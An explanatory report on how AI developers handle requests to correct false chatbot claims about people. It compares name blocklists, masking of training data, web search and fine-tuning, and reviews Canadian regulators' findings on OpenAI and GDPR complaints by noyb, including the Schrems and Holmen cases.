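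Masking the documents about a person does not remove fabricated claims, because a model can make these up without a source. Binns and Edwards imagine a woman called Mia Müller who appears nowhere in the training data. The model may still be more likely to write that she "has lied" if other people called Mia and other people called Müller have often appeared in texts about lying.

Even so, masking might reduce fabrications indirectly. Models seem more likely to decline a question about an unfamiliar name than about a half-familiar one, so a tool that hid nearly every mention of Pascoe could make false claims about her less likely. A plumber who shares a footballer's name might be worse off, because the tool would hide the pages about the plumber and leave those about the footballer. The model would then recognise the name but have only the footballer's history to draw on. No published study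 appears to have compared false claims about private people in models trained with and without masking. OpenAI's low error rates for GPT-5 do not show whether masking protects private people, because they come from questions about well-known people, whose names the tool mostly leaves in the text.

Masking also removes true information. The loss is probably small for people with very little written about them, because models rarely recall facts about them anyway. It is greater for someone with moderate coverage, such as a local campaigner whom the tool classes as private.

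Masking names in training data can also undermine corrections. One way to make a correction last is to publish a true account for the next model to learn from. If the account concerns a private person, the masking tool hides their name there too, so the model learns that somebody was wrongly accused but not who. To prevent this, developers would have to exempt verified corrections from masking, which would mean keeping a list of the people concerned and the accusations against them.

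Masking trillions of words takes a lot of computing, but the developer does it once per dataset, not once per complaint. It doesn't change a model that has already been trained. OpenAI keeps the raw text, so later models are protected only if the company masks the text again or reuses the masked copy for each one. If a person's deletion request succeeds, OpenAI also removes their verified details from future training runs and from ChatGPT's answers.

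### Search prompted by a correction request

OpenAI's newest measure is meant to supply accurate information. After someone asks for a correction, the company can "nudge" ChatGPT to search the web when a user asks about that person, then answer from current pages and cite them. ChatGPT already searches when a question seems to need recent or very specific information, or when a user switches search on, and the nudge makes a search more likely for questions about the person who complained.

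Web search has clear advantages over a block: users get an answer, they can check its sources, and a correction on a web page can take effect without any training. In OpenAI's own tests, browsing reduced GPT-5-Thinking's errors about well-known people. After OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer", The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the professor's trouble with the watch list. ChatGPT replied that it had no direct information on this in its training data. A search should have helped, because several mainstream newspapers had covered it.

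OpenAI told the regulators that the new measure effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate answers. The regulators accepted that the measure, together with OpenAI's other tools, gives people an adequate way to get a correction. But they also noted in the same findings that search is optional and does not always run, so it does not fully resolve their concerns about accuracy. The second assessment is more convincing, because a nudge does not guarantee a search. The software also has to recognise that a question is about the person who complained, so it has the same problems as the blocklist with shared names and questions that mention no name.

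A model that searches the web may also fetch a false page, or misread a correct one, as AI Overviews sometimes do. Binns and Edwards add that a model may mix in material from its weights that is in none of the fetched pages. If the false claim is still in the weights, the model may therefore present it next to real citations, making it look better supported than before.

How much a web search helps depends on what people have published about the subject. Dozens of articles identify Hood as the whistleblower. If a model falsely calls a plumber a thief, there is unlikely to be an article reporting that he never stole anything, and a search may find only his website and two customer reviews. These don't contradict the accusation, so the model has to treat the lack of evidence as a reason not to repeat it. A small firm can improve its chances of being described correctly by publishing a clear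 statement of the facts, preferably on a site that AI search products often cite.

Web search can also reduce privacy. In the regulators' tests, GPT-4 with browsing gave out more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it, though other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. A person who complains about one false claim could find that ChatGPT now reveals true facts they would rather keep private.

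When a company instructs its model to search the web for every question about a person, each answer takes somewhat longer and uses more computing power. If the company keeps this instruction, it doesn't need to correct each new model separately. The answer may still change from month to month as pages appear and disappear. Search also can't help if the company blocks the person's name, because a filter that stops every answer containing "Brian Hood" will stop accurate, well-sourced answers too.

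### How the methods compare

In the table, "other products" means those that businesses build on the same developer's models.

| Method | Does it state the truth? | Does it hide true facts? | Does it cover rewordings? | Does it reach other products? | Does it last through retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | No | Yes, about everyone with that name | Only if the name appears | Not unless they use the list | Yes, while the company keeps the entry |
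| Detail-level blocking | No | A few, including denials of the claim | Some, depending on how it detects the claim | Not unless they use the filter | Yes, while the company keeps the entry |
| Masking of training data | No | Yes, mainly about private people | Yes for what it keeps out of the weights, but the model can still guess | Yes, if they run on the newly trained model | Only if each new run uses masked text |
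| Search after a request | Often, if good pages exist | No | Only if the software recognises the person | Only if they search in the same way | Yes, while the company keeps the instruction |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, if there is a true answer to teach | Sometimes, through side effects or learned refusals | Many, but not all | Yes, if they run on the changed weights | Not through a fresh run; continued training may weaken it |
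| Model editing | Yes, if there is a true answer to insert | Sometimes, by disturbing related facts | Many, but often not reversed questions | Yes, if they run on the changed weights | Not through a fresh run; continued training may weaken it |
| Unlearning | No | Yes, if they were in the removed text or close to it | Unreliably, since rewording can recover the claim | Yes, if they run on the changed weights | Only if the text also stays out of the next run |

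## What happens when someone asks an AI company for a correction

A correction request asks a company to stop its model from making a specific false claim about the sender, and preferably to have the model give the true answer instead. Privacy laws also let people ask a company to give them a copy of the information it holds about them (access), stop using that information (objection) or delete it (erasure). Companies often take all of these requests through the same form. Even if a company grants someone's access, objection and erasure requests, its model could still repeat a false accusation about them, because a model can make up a claim that the company has never stored.

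A correction request usually also gives the company notice that a particular claim is false, which can affect the company's legal position. Clicking a thumbs-down button gives much weaker notice, because it doesn't tell the company which statement is wrong or why.

### The Canadian investigation

On 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint report on OpenAI. It is the fullest public account of how a company handles these requests. According to the federal office, the case began in April 2023, when one person complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their information without consent. The federal office closed that complaint a month later, and the four offices opened a broader investigation.

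The offices examined ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took written submissions from OpenAI, interviewed its employees, and tested ChatGPT as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024. When they sent OpenAI their preliminary findings, the company replied with a list of new measures for later models, which the offices had not tested.

Canada's federal privacy law requires information about people to be as accurate as its purpose demands. An error in a wedding speech matters less than one in notes on a job applicant, and OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT for both, provided a human reviewed any high-stakes decision. OpenAI's accuracy figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came from nine internal tests on subjects such as history, mathematics and code, none of which measured accuracy about people. GPT-4 was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 points lower on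 average.

The offices concluded that users could not tell whether an answer about someone was accurate enough for their purpose. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. GPT-3.5 gave no sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it searched the web. OpenAI had relied on a similarly small disclaimer when it replied to Brian Hood.

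The federal and Alberta offices found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules. British Columbia's office found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person it described or where OpenAI disclosed the answer to another organisation. Quebec's rule applies only to information used to make a decision about someone, and the province's regulator had no evidence that ChatGPT had used false information this way.

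The offices had recommended that OpenAI measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people, tell users the result, and either link a source for each piece of personal information or mark it as unsourced. OpenAI instead pointed to its newer accuracy tests and to web search, and agreed to publicise an article about ChatGPT's reliability. The federal office accepted this. Marking unsourced facts would probably have helped little-known people more, because readers would have seen that an invented conviction had no source.

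### From request to remedy

Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells people that John Smith, a plumber in Truro, went to prison. He can email OpenAI or use its online form. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, he doesn't need a ChatGPT account, and an authorised representative can apply for him. He has to list the personal details that appear in the answers, link to the chats, give detailed reasons, and prove his identity, for example with a government-issued document.

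Smith can ask OpenAI for a correction, at least in Europe, even though the option on the form is called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". In its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI invites requests for "correction or removal" but promises only to consider them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

The company's request for chat links is an early obstacle. The person asking for a correction may have heard of the claim from a customer who has already closed the conversation, and unless they can get the same answer themselves, they have no chat to link to.

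If OpenAI can verify that the information concerns the person asking for the correction, it checks whether the model produces the claim. A short test can miss a claim that appears only in some answers, or one that came from an older version of the model or a web search the reviewer does not repeat. A link to the original chat should help, because it shows that ChatGPT gave the answer at least once.

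OpenAI then decides case by case. Its help page lists nine factors, including accuracy, the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and the public interest in keeping it available. OpenAI treats no single factor as decisive. This balancing makes sense for a true conviction from twenty years ago, where the person's privacy competes with other people's interest in knowing, but much less sense for a conviction that never happened, since the public gains nothing from believing in it.

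Most of the difficulty in getting a false claim corrected lies in proving it false. OpenAI judges accuracy from what the requester sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A court decision that settles the matter counts strongly in favour of removal. Hood could have sent news reports and court records showing that he exposed the bribery, but Smith has to show that something did not happen. An official certificate of his criminal record might be enough, if his country issues one. A charity treasurer falsely accused of mishandling donations in ChatGPT's output has no equivalent document. Audited accounts and a letter from the charity's regulator would help, but they might not prove the claim false.

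If OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT's claim about a plumber is false, it may fine-tune the model, block his name if that fails, or prompt ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about him. These remedies have very different effects on whether customers can find him, so his request should say that he wants a corrected answer and doesn't want his name blocked.

### People with common names

Many requests may fail because OpenAI cannot verify that the information is about the requester. When people ask what its training data contains about them, the company relies on identifiers such as an email address or telephone number. If someone has a common name and no such identifier appears beside it, OpenAI will tell them only whether the name occurs in the data. The Canadian offices found that OpenAI also neither corrects nor blocks a claim it cannot link to the requester. The company gave them no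 evidence of how many requesters it can identify.

Companies have good reasons for some caution. Without a check, a John Smith who did go to prison could claim that the conviction was someone else's and have it removed from the AI's answers. A passport wouldn't be enough, because it proves that the requester is called John Smith but not that the answer is about him.

An AI's answer often includes enough detail to show which person it is about. If ChatGPT describes "John Smith, a plumber in Truro", his customers will recognise him, and he can prove he is that plumber with a business registration or an invoice. If the answer gives only the name, even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell which John Smith is meant. OpenAI told the regulators that it takes shared names into account when it assesses a request, but the findings contain no explanation of how.

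The federal office was not very worried about the problem for access requests. It reasoned that text OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not legally be that individual's personal information, and that failing to hand it over poses limited risk. This is persuasive for scattered text in a training set but not for answers, because a false answer can clearly identify someone even if the company cannot trace a single document about them. The office's reasons for accepting OpenAI's new correction measures concern the difficulty of changing a model, not of identifying who is asking.

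This matters most for conflations. A model is especially likely to confuse people who share a name, so those who most need a correction may also find it hardest to pass the identity check.

### The public-figure test

OpenAI also considers whether the requester is a public figure. It told the Canadian offices that it looks for a significant internet presence, generally a Wikipedia page. It may refuse to remove true information about a public figure, particularly if the information is part of their public persona, such as a subject they have been outspoken about. The offices did not get enough evidence to judge whether this process was effective or appropriate.

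Whether someone has a Wikipedia page is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of public importance. The mayor of a small district may not have one, although voters have good reason to ask about the mayor's record, and a private person caught up in a notorious crime may have one against their will. OpenAI's help page describes a broader test, which considers whether someone has a public or professional role and whether the information relates to it. Under that test, a plumber's prison sentence for defrauding customers might count as professional information, even though he is a private person in the ordinary sense.

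Whether someone is a public figure should affect how a company corrects a false claim about them more than whether it does. Blocking every answer about a mayor harms the public more than blocking every answer about someone few people ask about. But OpenAI describes blocking only particular details as a tool for public figures, so a private person who depends on being found may be worse off if the company blocks every answer about them instead.

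### Why the Canadian offices reached different conclusions

All four offices found that OpenAI had failed to give people a proper way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated about them. They disagreed about whether the company had since done enough, but most of that disagreement was about matters other than correction.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but that its changes and promises, if kept, settle the matter. According to its *Backgrounder*, a summary of the case, the office expects those measures to significantly reduce the remaining risk to individuals. It also considered that OpenAI had retired the two models. On correction, it accepted that OpenAI could hardly guarantee that ChatGPT would never repeat a false statement, and that the company's new tools were an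 adequate remedy.

Alberta and British Columbia left the matter unresolved because their laws have stricter rules on consent. OpenAI trained its models on text collected from the web, and the two offices found that it had not obtained consent from the people described in that text and could not do so, which a better correction form would not change. Quebec considered the issues of individual rights, including correction, conditionally resolved, but not the issues of consent and data retention. OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had complied with the laws in most respects.

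OpenAI made further promises with deadlines of three and six months, which ran out in August and November 2026, and agreed to send the offices quarterly progress reports. The promises cover clearer notices about training, more readable copies of users' own data, controls on old datasets, and a test of protections for young relatives of public figures. None of them changes how the company handles requests to correct false answers, for which the federal finding relies on measures OpenAI said it had already introduced.

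### A complaint that took almost two years

A European case better shows how long a dispute can take. It concerned access and objection rather than a false claim, but the main difficulty was the same, finding one person's data in a training set. The dates come from the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which does not name the complainant.

| Date | What happened |
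|---|---|
| 17 June 2023 | The person asks OpenAI for all their data used in training, its legal basis for using it, and the names of those who supplied or received it |
| 4 October 2023 | Dissatisfied with the reply, they complain to the Dutch data protection authority |
| 2 April 2024 | The Dutch authority passes the complaint to Ireland, which is responsible for OpenAI's European company |
| 25 September 2024 | The Irish regulator writes to OpenAI |
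| 16 October 2024 | OpenAI sends the person a copy of the data it holds about them and explains its training and retention |
| 17 October 2024 | The person replies that they are still dissatisfied, and objects to the use of their data for training |
| 4 November 2024 | OpenAI explains the limits of its search and promises to filter their data in future |
| 1 April 2025 | The Irish regulator tells the Dutch authority that it considers the matter settled |
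| 9 May 2025 | The Irish regulator signs the record |

Most of the delay came from the authorities. The Irish authority first wrote to OpenAI almost a year after the complaint, and OpenAI replied in three weeks.

OpenAI explained that its training text has no index like a search engine's, and that it does not link passages to particular people. It could search for a specific identifier, and a search for the person's verified email address had found nothing. It acknowledged that such a search could not find everything about them. A local news report, for example, would normally name someone without printing their email address.

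In response to the objection, OpenAI promised to filter the person's "verified personal data" out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. It told the Canadian offices that such data can include a name. Articles about the person can still end up in the next model's training data if the company filters only an email address, but filtering a name risks removing information about other people who share it.

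The complaint was also settled without the person confirming that they accepted the outcome. The Data Protection Commission asked them to reply by a set date if they were unhappy with it, and treated the complaint as withdrawn when it heard nothing. The person may have been satisfied or may have given up. Anyone in the same position who still sees a false claim should answer every letter from the regulator, because silence can close the case.

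### Requests to other companies

Anthropic accepts correction requests from people who don't use its Claude chatbot, and from agents who can show they are authorised to act for someone else. Where European or British data protection law applies, it says it will respond within a month of receiving a verifiable request, with up to two more months if the request is complex. It promises a "reasonable effort" to correct a false answer, but warns that this may not always be possible. In separate instructions, Anthropic asks for the person's name and email address, the prompt, any web addresses the answer cited, and a screenshot or details of the answer. It may refuse for a lawful reason, such as a public interest in keeping the information available.

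Google handles correction requests differently for its chatbot and its search summaries. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells people that some privacy laws, including the European Union's, may give them a right to have inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers corrected. They can apply through the Help Centre or choose "Report legal issue" in the menu below the answer. For search summaries, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* asks users to send feedback if something looks wrong. Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing* also directs people who find factual errors to a feedback link, and warns that reporting a search result will not necessarily lead to its removal.

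These companies promise little about later versions of their models. OpenAI promises the most. After a successful removal request, it filters the person's verified details from future training data, but it does not guarantee what the next model will output. Anthropic says it may reuse the same training material for newer versions. Google makes no promise either way in its instructions for correcting Gemini. Someone who gets a correction therefore has to check each new version and may have to apply again.

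Organisations have fewer options, because the privacy routes cover information about individuals. A charity can't send a passport as identification, and a false claim that it misused money isn't necessarily personal data about anyone. Its director could apply if the AI's answer names them. A sole trader who works under their own name has a stronger case, since a claim about the business is also a claim about the person. A three-person firm named after one partner is somewhere in between, and it would help if that partner explained why readers will think the accusation is about them.

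A firm can send feedback, but a legal complaint is a stronger option. Google lists defamation among the common grounds for legal removal requests, and companies can sue for defamation in many countries. However, when Google removes something under local law, it usually does so only in the country concerned. It may also not respond to a formal letter. Android Authority reports that the two Munich publishers sued after Google did not answer theirs.

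OpenAI's European privacy policy does not cover content it processes for business customers. If the false answer came from a lender's software, for example, the person should complain to the lender as well and ask which model and version the software uses.

It is hard to tell how well these processes work, because neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's policy gives figures for requests received, granted or refused. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that people rarely ask for access to training data, but supplied no recent statistics. Google counts requests made under the "right to be forgotten" in search, which shows that a company can keep such records. For AI answers, the most useful figures would be the share of requesters who pass the identity check, the share who get a true answer instead of a block, and the share whose error returns in the next version.

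### Correcting the source page

If an answer cites a page that contains the error, it makes sense to contact the page's owner and the AI company at the same time. OpenAI warns that removing something from ChatGPT does not remove it from websites or search engines, and correcting a website doesn't oblige an AI company to do anything.

Corrections to a page can also take time to appear in Google's answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* quotes Google's guidance that its software may take from several days to several months to revisit a page. The page's owner can ask Google to revisit it sooner. Owners can also use Google's "preview controls" to limit how its search features use their content. An owner who can't correct an old article immediately could keep it out of AI answers this way in the meantime.

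Some organisations block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages for training. OpenAI lets any website block its crawler, GPTBot. If a firm publishes a correction on its website but blocks GPTBot, OpenAI is less likely to train its next model on the true account. A firm that wants to keep the rest of its site out of training data can unblock only the page with the correction.

Before asking a newspaper to amend an article, the person should read it in full to check that it contains the error. If no page contains the claim, it is better to publish a true account and ask the AI company for a correction.

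### What evidence to keep

A company cannot check a complaint that "ChatGPT says I'm a criminal" without knowing what the user asked. The most useful record includes the exact prompt, the complete answer and all earlier messages in the conversation. Earlier messages matter because the user may have supplied the accusation, for instance by asking the model to write a story about a corrupt plumber. If a screenshot shows only the damaging sentence, the company may suspect that this happened.

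The record should also include:

- the date, time and time zone;
- the product, and the model version if the screen shows one;
- the language of the question, and whether memory features were on;
- whether the model searched the web, with saved copies of the pages it cited;
- a link to the chat, where the product offers one;
- the number of times the person asked, including the times when the answer was correct.

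The saved copies matter because a page can change before anyone reviews the request. Counting the correct answers gives a baseline for testing any later fix. A person who reports that the claim appeared in six of twenty answers is also more credible than one who reports that it always appears, especially if the company gets a correct answer on its first try.

Temporary chats are convenient for testing because they don't draw on earlier conversations, but OpenAI deletes them within 30 days unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep them, and Google keeps Gemini's for 72 hours. The person should save the answer immediately. If a customer saw the claim first, the person should ask them that day for a screenshot and a short note of what they asked the AI and what they did afterwards. A note that the customer cancelled a job because of the answer may be the only evidence of financial loss.

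Proof that the claim is false belongs in the same file, along with copies of the request, any automatic acknowledgement, and every reply. An online form may not leave the sender a dated copy, as an email does, so it helps to photograph the completed form before submitting it. These dates show when the company first knew about the specific claim and how long it took to act, which a regulator or court may want to know.

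## Accuracy and rectification under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on how organisations handle information about living people, applies in the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. People there can rely on it if a chatbot's answers contain false claims about them. Each country has an authority that enforces the GDPR, and the authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Vienna campaign group noyb has brought two GDPR complaints about false answers from ChatGPT. Both were still pending in late 2026, so the main legal questions remain open.

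### What the GDPR requires

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained. Whether data count as inaccurate depends on what the organisation uses them for.

Article 16 of the GDPR lets individuals require an organisation to rectify inaccurate data about them "without undue delay", and to complete incomplete data, for instance by adding a statement. Article 17 lets them require erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data or is using it unlawfully. Inaccuracy is not one of these grounds, although someone can argue that using data in breach of the accuracy principle is unlawful. Article 17 also has exceptions, including one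 for freedom of expression and information. The GDPR does not cover information about the dead or most information about companies.

### Max Schrems's date of birth

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him instead of answering that it didn't have the information.

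Schrems asked OpenAI to rectify or erase the date. The company refused, saying it could not correct the data. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. He had also asked for a copy of his data, and noyb complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it processed, where the data came from or who received it.

The Austrian authority tried to settle the dispute. In June 2024 OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply about his data, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority concluded that the case was not a matter for Austria alone, and by January 2025 it was with a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In late October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed the case, its *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as pending.

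OpenAI has since described to the Canadian regulators a way of blocking individual details about a person. This could presumably hide Schrems's birthday without hiding anything else about him, but ChatGPT would still not give the right date.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The second complaint concerns a far more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) recounts that he asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged seven and ten, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this happened, but Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to a real one. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what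 noyb calls a template answer.

On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen, and to temporarily limit OpenAI's use of his data. It also suggested a fine. In the complaint, noyb relied only on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) and made no claim under Article 16.

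By then, a newer version of ChatGPT searched the web when someone asked who a person was, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The group gave several reasons for going ahead anyway. The original conversation was still available at its link. The false data might still be in the model, and because ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, the false answer might itself have become training material. Holmen could not check either possibility because OpenAI did not give people proper access to their data.

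The last reason is hard to answer, because Holmen cannot know what the model would write about him without a web search or in another company's product. The claim that false data remain in the model is weaker, because the murder story appears to be a fabrication. The weights may therefore contain no stored accusation, only a tendency to guess when prompted with his name. The group also suggests that only retraining the whole model could give him certainty, but a newly trained model can also guess and might produce a different accusation.

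The group tried to keep the case out of Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. The group therefore named the American company that runs the model in its complaint, and argued that the Dublin office employs mostly sales and customer staff and has no real say over the model. This did not work, and by 30 June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission was the lead authority. On its page for the case, noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

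Ireland's Data Protection Commission has published little that would help predict its decision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) includes a chapter of observations on AI, with headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. The publication covers the Commission's advisory work with companies, which is separate from its handling of complaints.

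### Whether an answer is personal data

The complainants argue that an answer about a named person is personal data, that a false answer is inaccurate data, that the company must rectify inaccurate data without delay, and that hiding it does not count as rectifying it.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), by Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, questions whether this covers every invented statement about someone identifiable. In their view, it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a crime story and names the villain after a neighbour, no sensible reader learns anything about the neighbour. This limit is reasonable, but it would not help OpenAI in Holmen's case, because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact and attached them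 to his full name and home town.

A false statement about a person can still be personal data. Otherwise, the right to rectification would have nothing to apply to. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out how national authorities should treat AI models, mentions inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically.

Shared names are more difficult. A one-line answer that John Smith went to prison does not identify anyone by itself, but a customer who asks about the plumber John Smith knows whom they mean. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, would judge this from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and see the answers, so the answer can be personal data about the plumber even if OpenAI has no idea which John Smith he is. The GDPR partly allows for this. Under Article 11,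 a company that cannot identify someone need not rectify their data until they supply information that identifies them.

### Whether a false answer is inaccurate data

Because accuracy depends on purpose, a company can argue that its chatbot exists to generate plausible text and warns users about errors, so a false answer is not inaccurate for that purpose. *Nowak* (2017) gives this argument some support. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, since an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, a saved chat is an accurate record of what ChatGPT answered, even if the answer was false. That could make it harder for Holmen to have the old conversation treated as inaccurate data.

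This defence is weak for new answers, though, because people who ask who Holmen is want to know about Holmen, not what ChatGPT tends to generate. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which the national authorities set up in 2023 to coordinate their work, considered this problem in its May 2024 report. According to the law firm William Fry, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processed the data to train the model, not to provide accurate information. But it was concerned that users would mistake made-up output for fact, and it expected OpenAI to inform them properly about how ChatGPT produces its answers.

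The taskforce found that such warnings help to prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports the same conclusion. This is the closest European regulators have come to deciding the question, and it is bad for a company that relies on a disclaimer. But the taskforce offered only "preliminary views", as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out, and did not specify how accurate ChatGPT has to be.

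Britain has its own version of the GDPR with the same accuracy principle. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on accuracy in generative AI in 2024 and also took the view that how accurate a tool must be depends on its purpose. A tool that helps game designers invent storylines need not be accurate, whereas one that summarises customers' complaints must be. By this test, web search weakens the companies' defence, because a product that fetches pages and cites them is plainly offering facts.

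### Whether the company must correct it

When Schrems asked for a correction, OpenAI replied that it could not make one. The accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps, which arguably excludes impossible ones, but Article 16 has no such qualification. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, drew the strictest conclusion, that a system which cannot produce accurate and transparent results must not generate data about individuals. Taken literally, this would probably make every general-purpose chatbot unlawful in Europe, since all of them make errors about people. Regulators are therefore likely to look for a milder reading.

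A company can no longer credibly claim that correction is impossible. OpenAI fine-tunes models to correct false claims about people, and *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on how the GDPR applies to these models, notes that developers can alter specific facts in them. The methods are imperfect, so the dispute is over which steps are reasonable. That should depend on the harm the false claim causes. A false accusation of child murder justifies more work, and a greater risk of making the model's other answers worse, than a wrong birthday does.

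A company cannot meet the requirement to correct inaccurate data "without delay" by promising a better version that is months away, so it needs an interim measure such as a filter or a web search. The accuracy principle also applies continuously, so if a company corrects one version and then releases another with the same false claim, it has a new problem under Article 5, even if it answered the original request properly.

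### Whether hiding the claim is enough

The group argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data it shares, so using a filter to block a false answer does not end the breach.

The history of search engines suggests that hiding information can be a sufficient remedy. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a person could require Google to remove certain links from the results for his name, even though the newspaper pages stayed online. If the only personal data in ChatGPT are in its answers, a filter that reliably stops the false answer would likewise end the unlawful processing.

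The comparison is imperfect because Google was linking to somebody else's page, whereas OpenAI runs the model that writes the accusation. Article 5(1)(d) also requires the company to erase or rectify inaccurate data, and a filter does neither if the false information is still in the weights. Even if a filter did count as erasure, it would not satisfy someone who had asked for rectification under Article 16. So the strength of noyb's objection to filters depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data, and European authorities disagree about that.

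### Whether the weights contain personal data

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued that large language models do not store personal data. It discusses the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A model splits the name into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights encode how fragments tend to combine. For example, "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German and not about any woman called Müller. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam scripts as personal data, but each of those, unlike a fragment, relates to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

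The authority also rejected the comparison with encryption, because no key turns the weights back into the training text. It accepted that researchers have made some models reproduce personal details from their training data. But such attacks usually take expertise and money and may be illegal, and checking the results requires access to the training data. Under the case law, data count as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means without disproportionate effort. According to the HmbBfDI, Denmark's authority had reached a similar view in 2023.

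Five months later the EDPB took a different approach in an opinion that the Irish regulator requested. It considers that personal data from the training text can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights in mathematical form. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and that a user could obtain such data through questions, intentionally or not. Authorities have to assess each model individually. A model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training cannot be anonymous.

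For well-known people, the EDPB's view is more convincing. The argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, since a text file is a series of numbers that stand for single letters. The HmbBfDI could reply that the original can be recovered exactly from a text file but not from a model. But a user can get a famous person's date of birth from a chatbot just by asking, without any special attack. The German federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has also stated that models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data, so German authorities are not united.

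Hamburg's description is more realistic for people about whom little is written. Models recall rare facts badly, and a model that cannot reliably produce anything true about a plumber may hold almost nothing about him. Fabrications are hard to classify under either position. The EDPB's test concerns people whose data the developer used in training, so it covers Holmen only if he was in the training text. In that case, the murder story could count as a false inference about him that users can obtain by asking. Nobody has shown whether ChatGPT learned his home town and the number of his sons or guessed them. Under either position, the answer ChatGPT gives about him is personal data.

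The two views have different consequences for corrections and retraining.

| Situation | If the weights contain no personal data | If the weights contain personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the current version | The person's rights cover only questions and answers, so a reliable filter or web search could be enough | The person's rights can reach the weights, so the company may have to fine-tune, edit or retrain the model |
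| Training a new version | The person can still exercise their rights over the training text | The same, and the authorities must assess the new weights separately |
| Another business using the model | It is responsible for its own answers but not for unlawful training by the developer | It should check whether the developer trained the model lawfully |

Even on the stricter view, an authority would not normally order a company to retrain a model over a false birthday. The EDPB leaves authorities to choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and training a leading model is enormously expensive. An order to fine-tune the model, as noyb requested for Holmen, is easier to justify. Neither view would guarantee that the next version is correct, since a new model can still generate a false answer.

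### Rectification without a record

A more basic criticism is that the right to rectification assumes there is a record that someone can find and change. If a credit agency wrongly lists a man as bankrupt, it can find and correct his entry, and its later reports will be accurate. A language model has no such entry. The training text has no index by person either, as OpenAI told the complainant in the access dispute that the Data Protection Commission closed in 2025. *Generative AI and data protection*, a legal study that draws on the European investigations, finds a tension between these models and the GDPR that affects individuals' rights and the law's principles and basic categories.

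Article 16 also fits future answers poorly. When Holmen asks that ChatGPT never again call him a murderer, he is asking about statements that do not yet exist, and it is odd to describe these as inaccurate data that a company holds today and can rectify.

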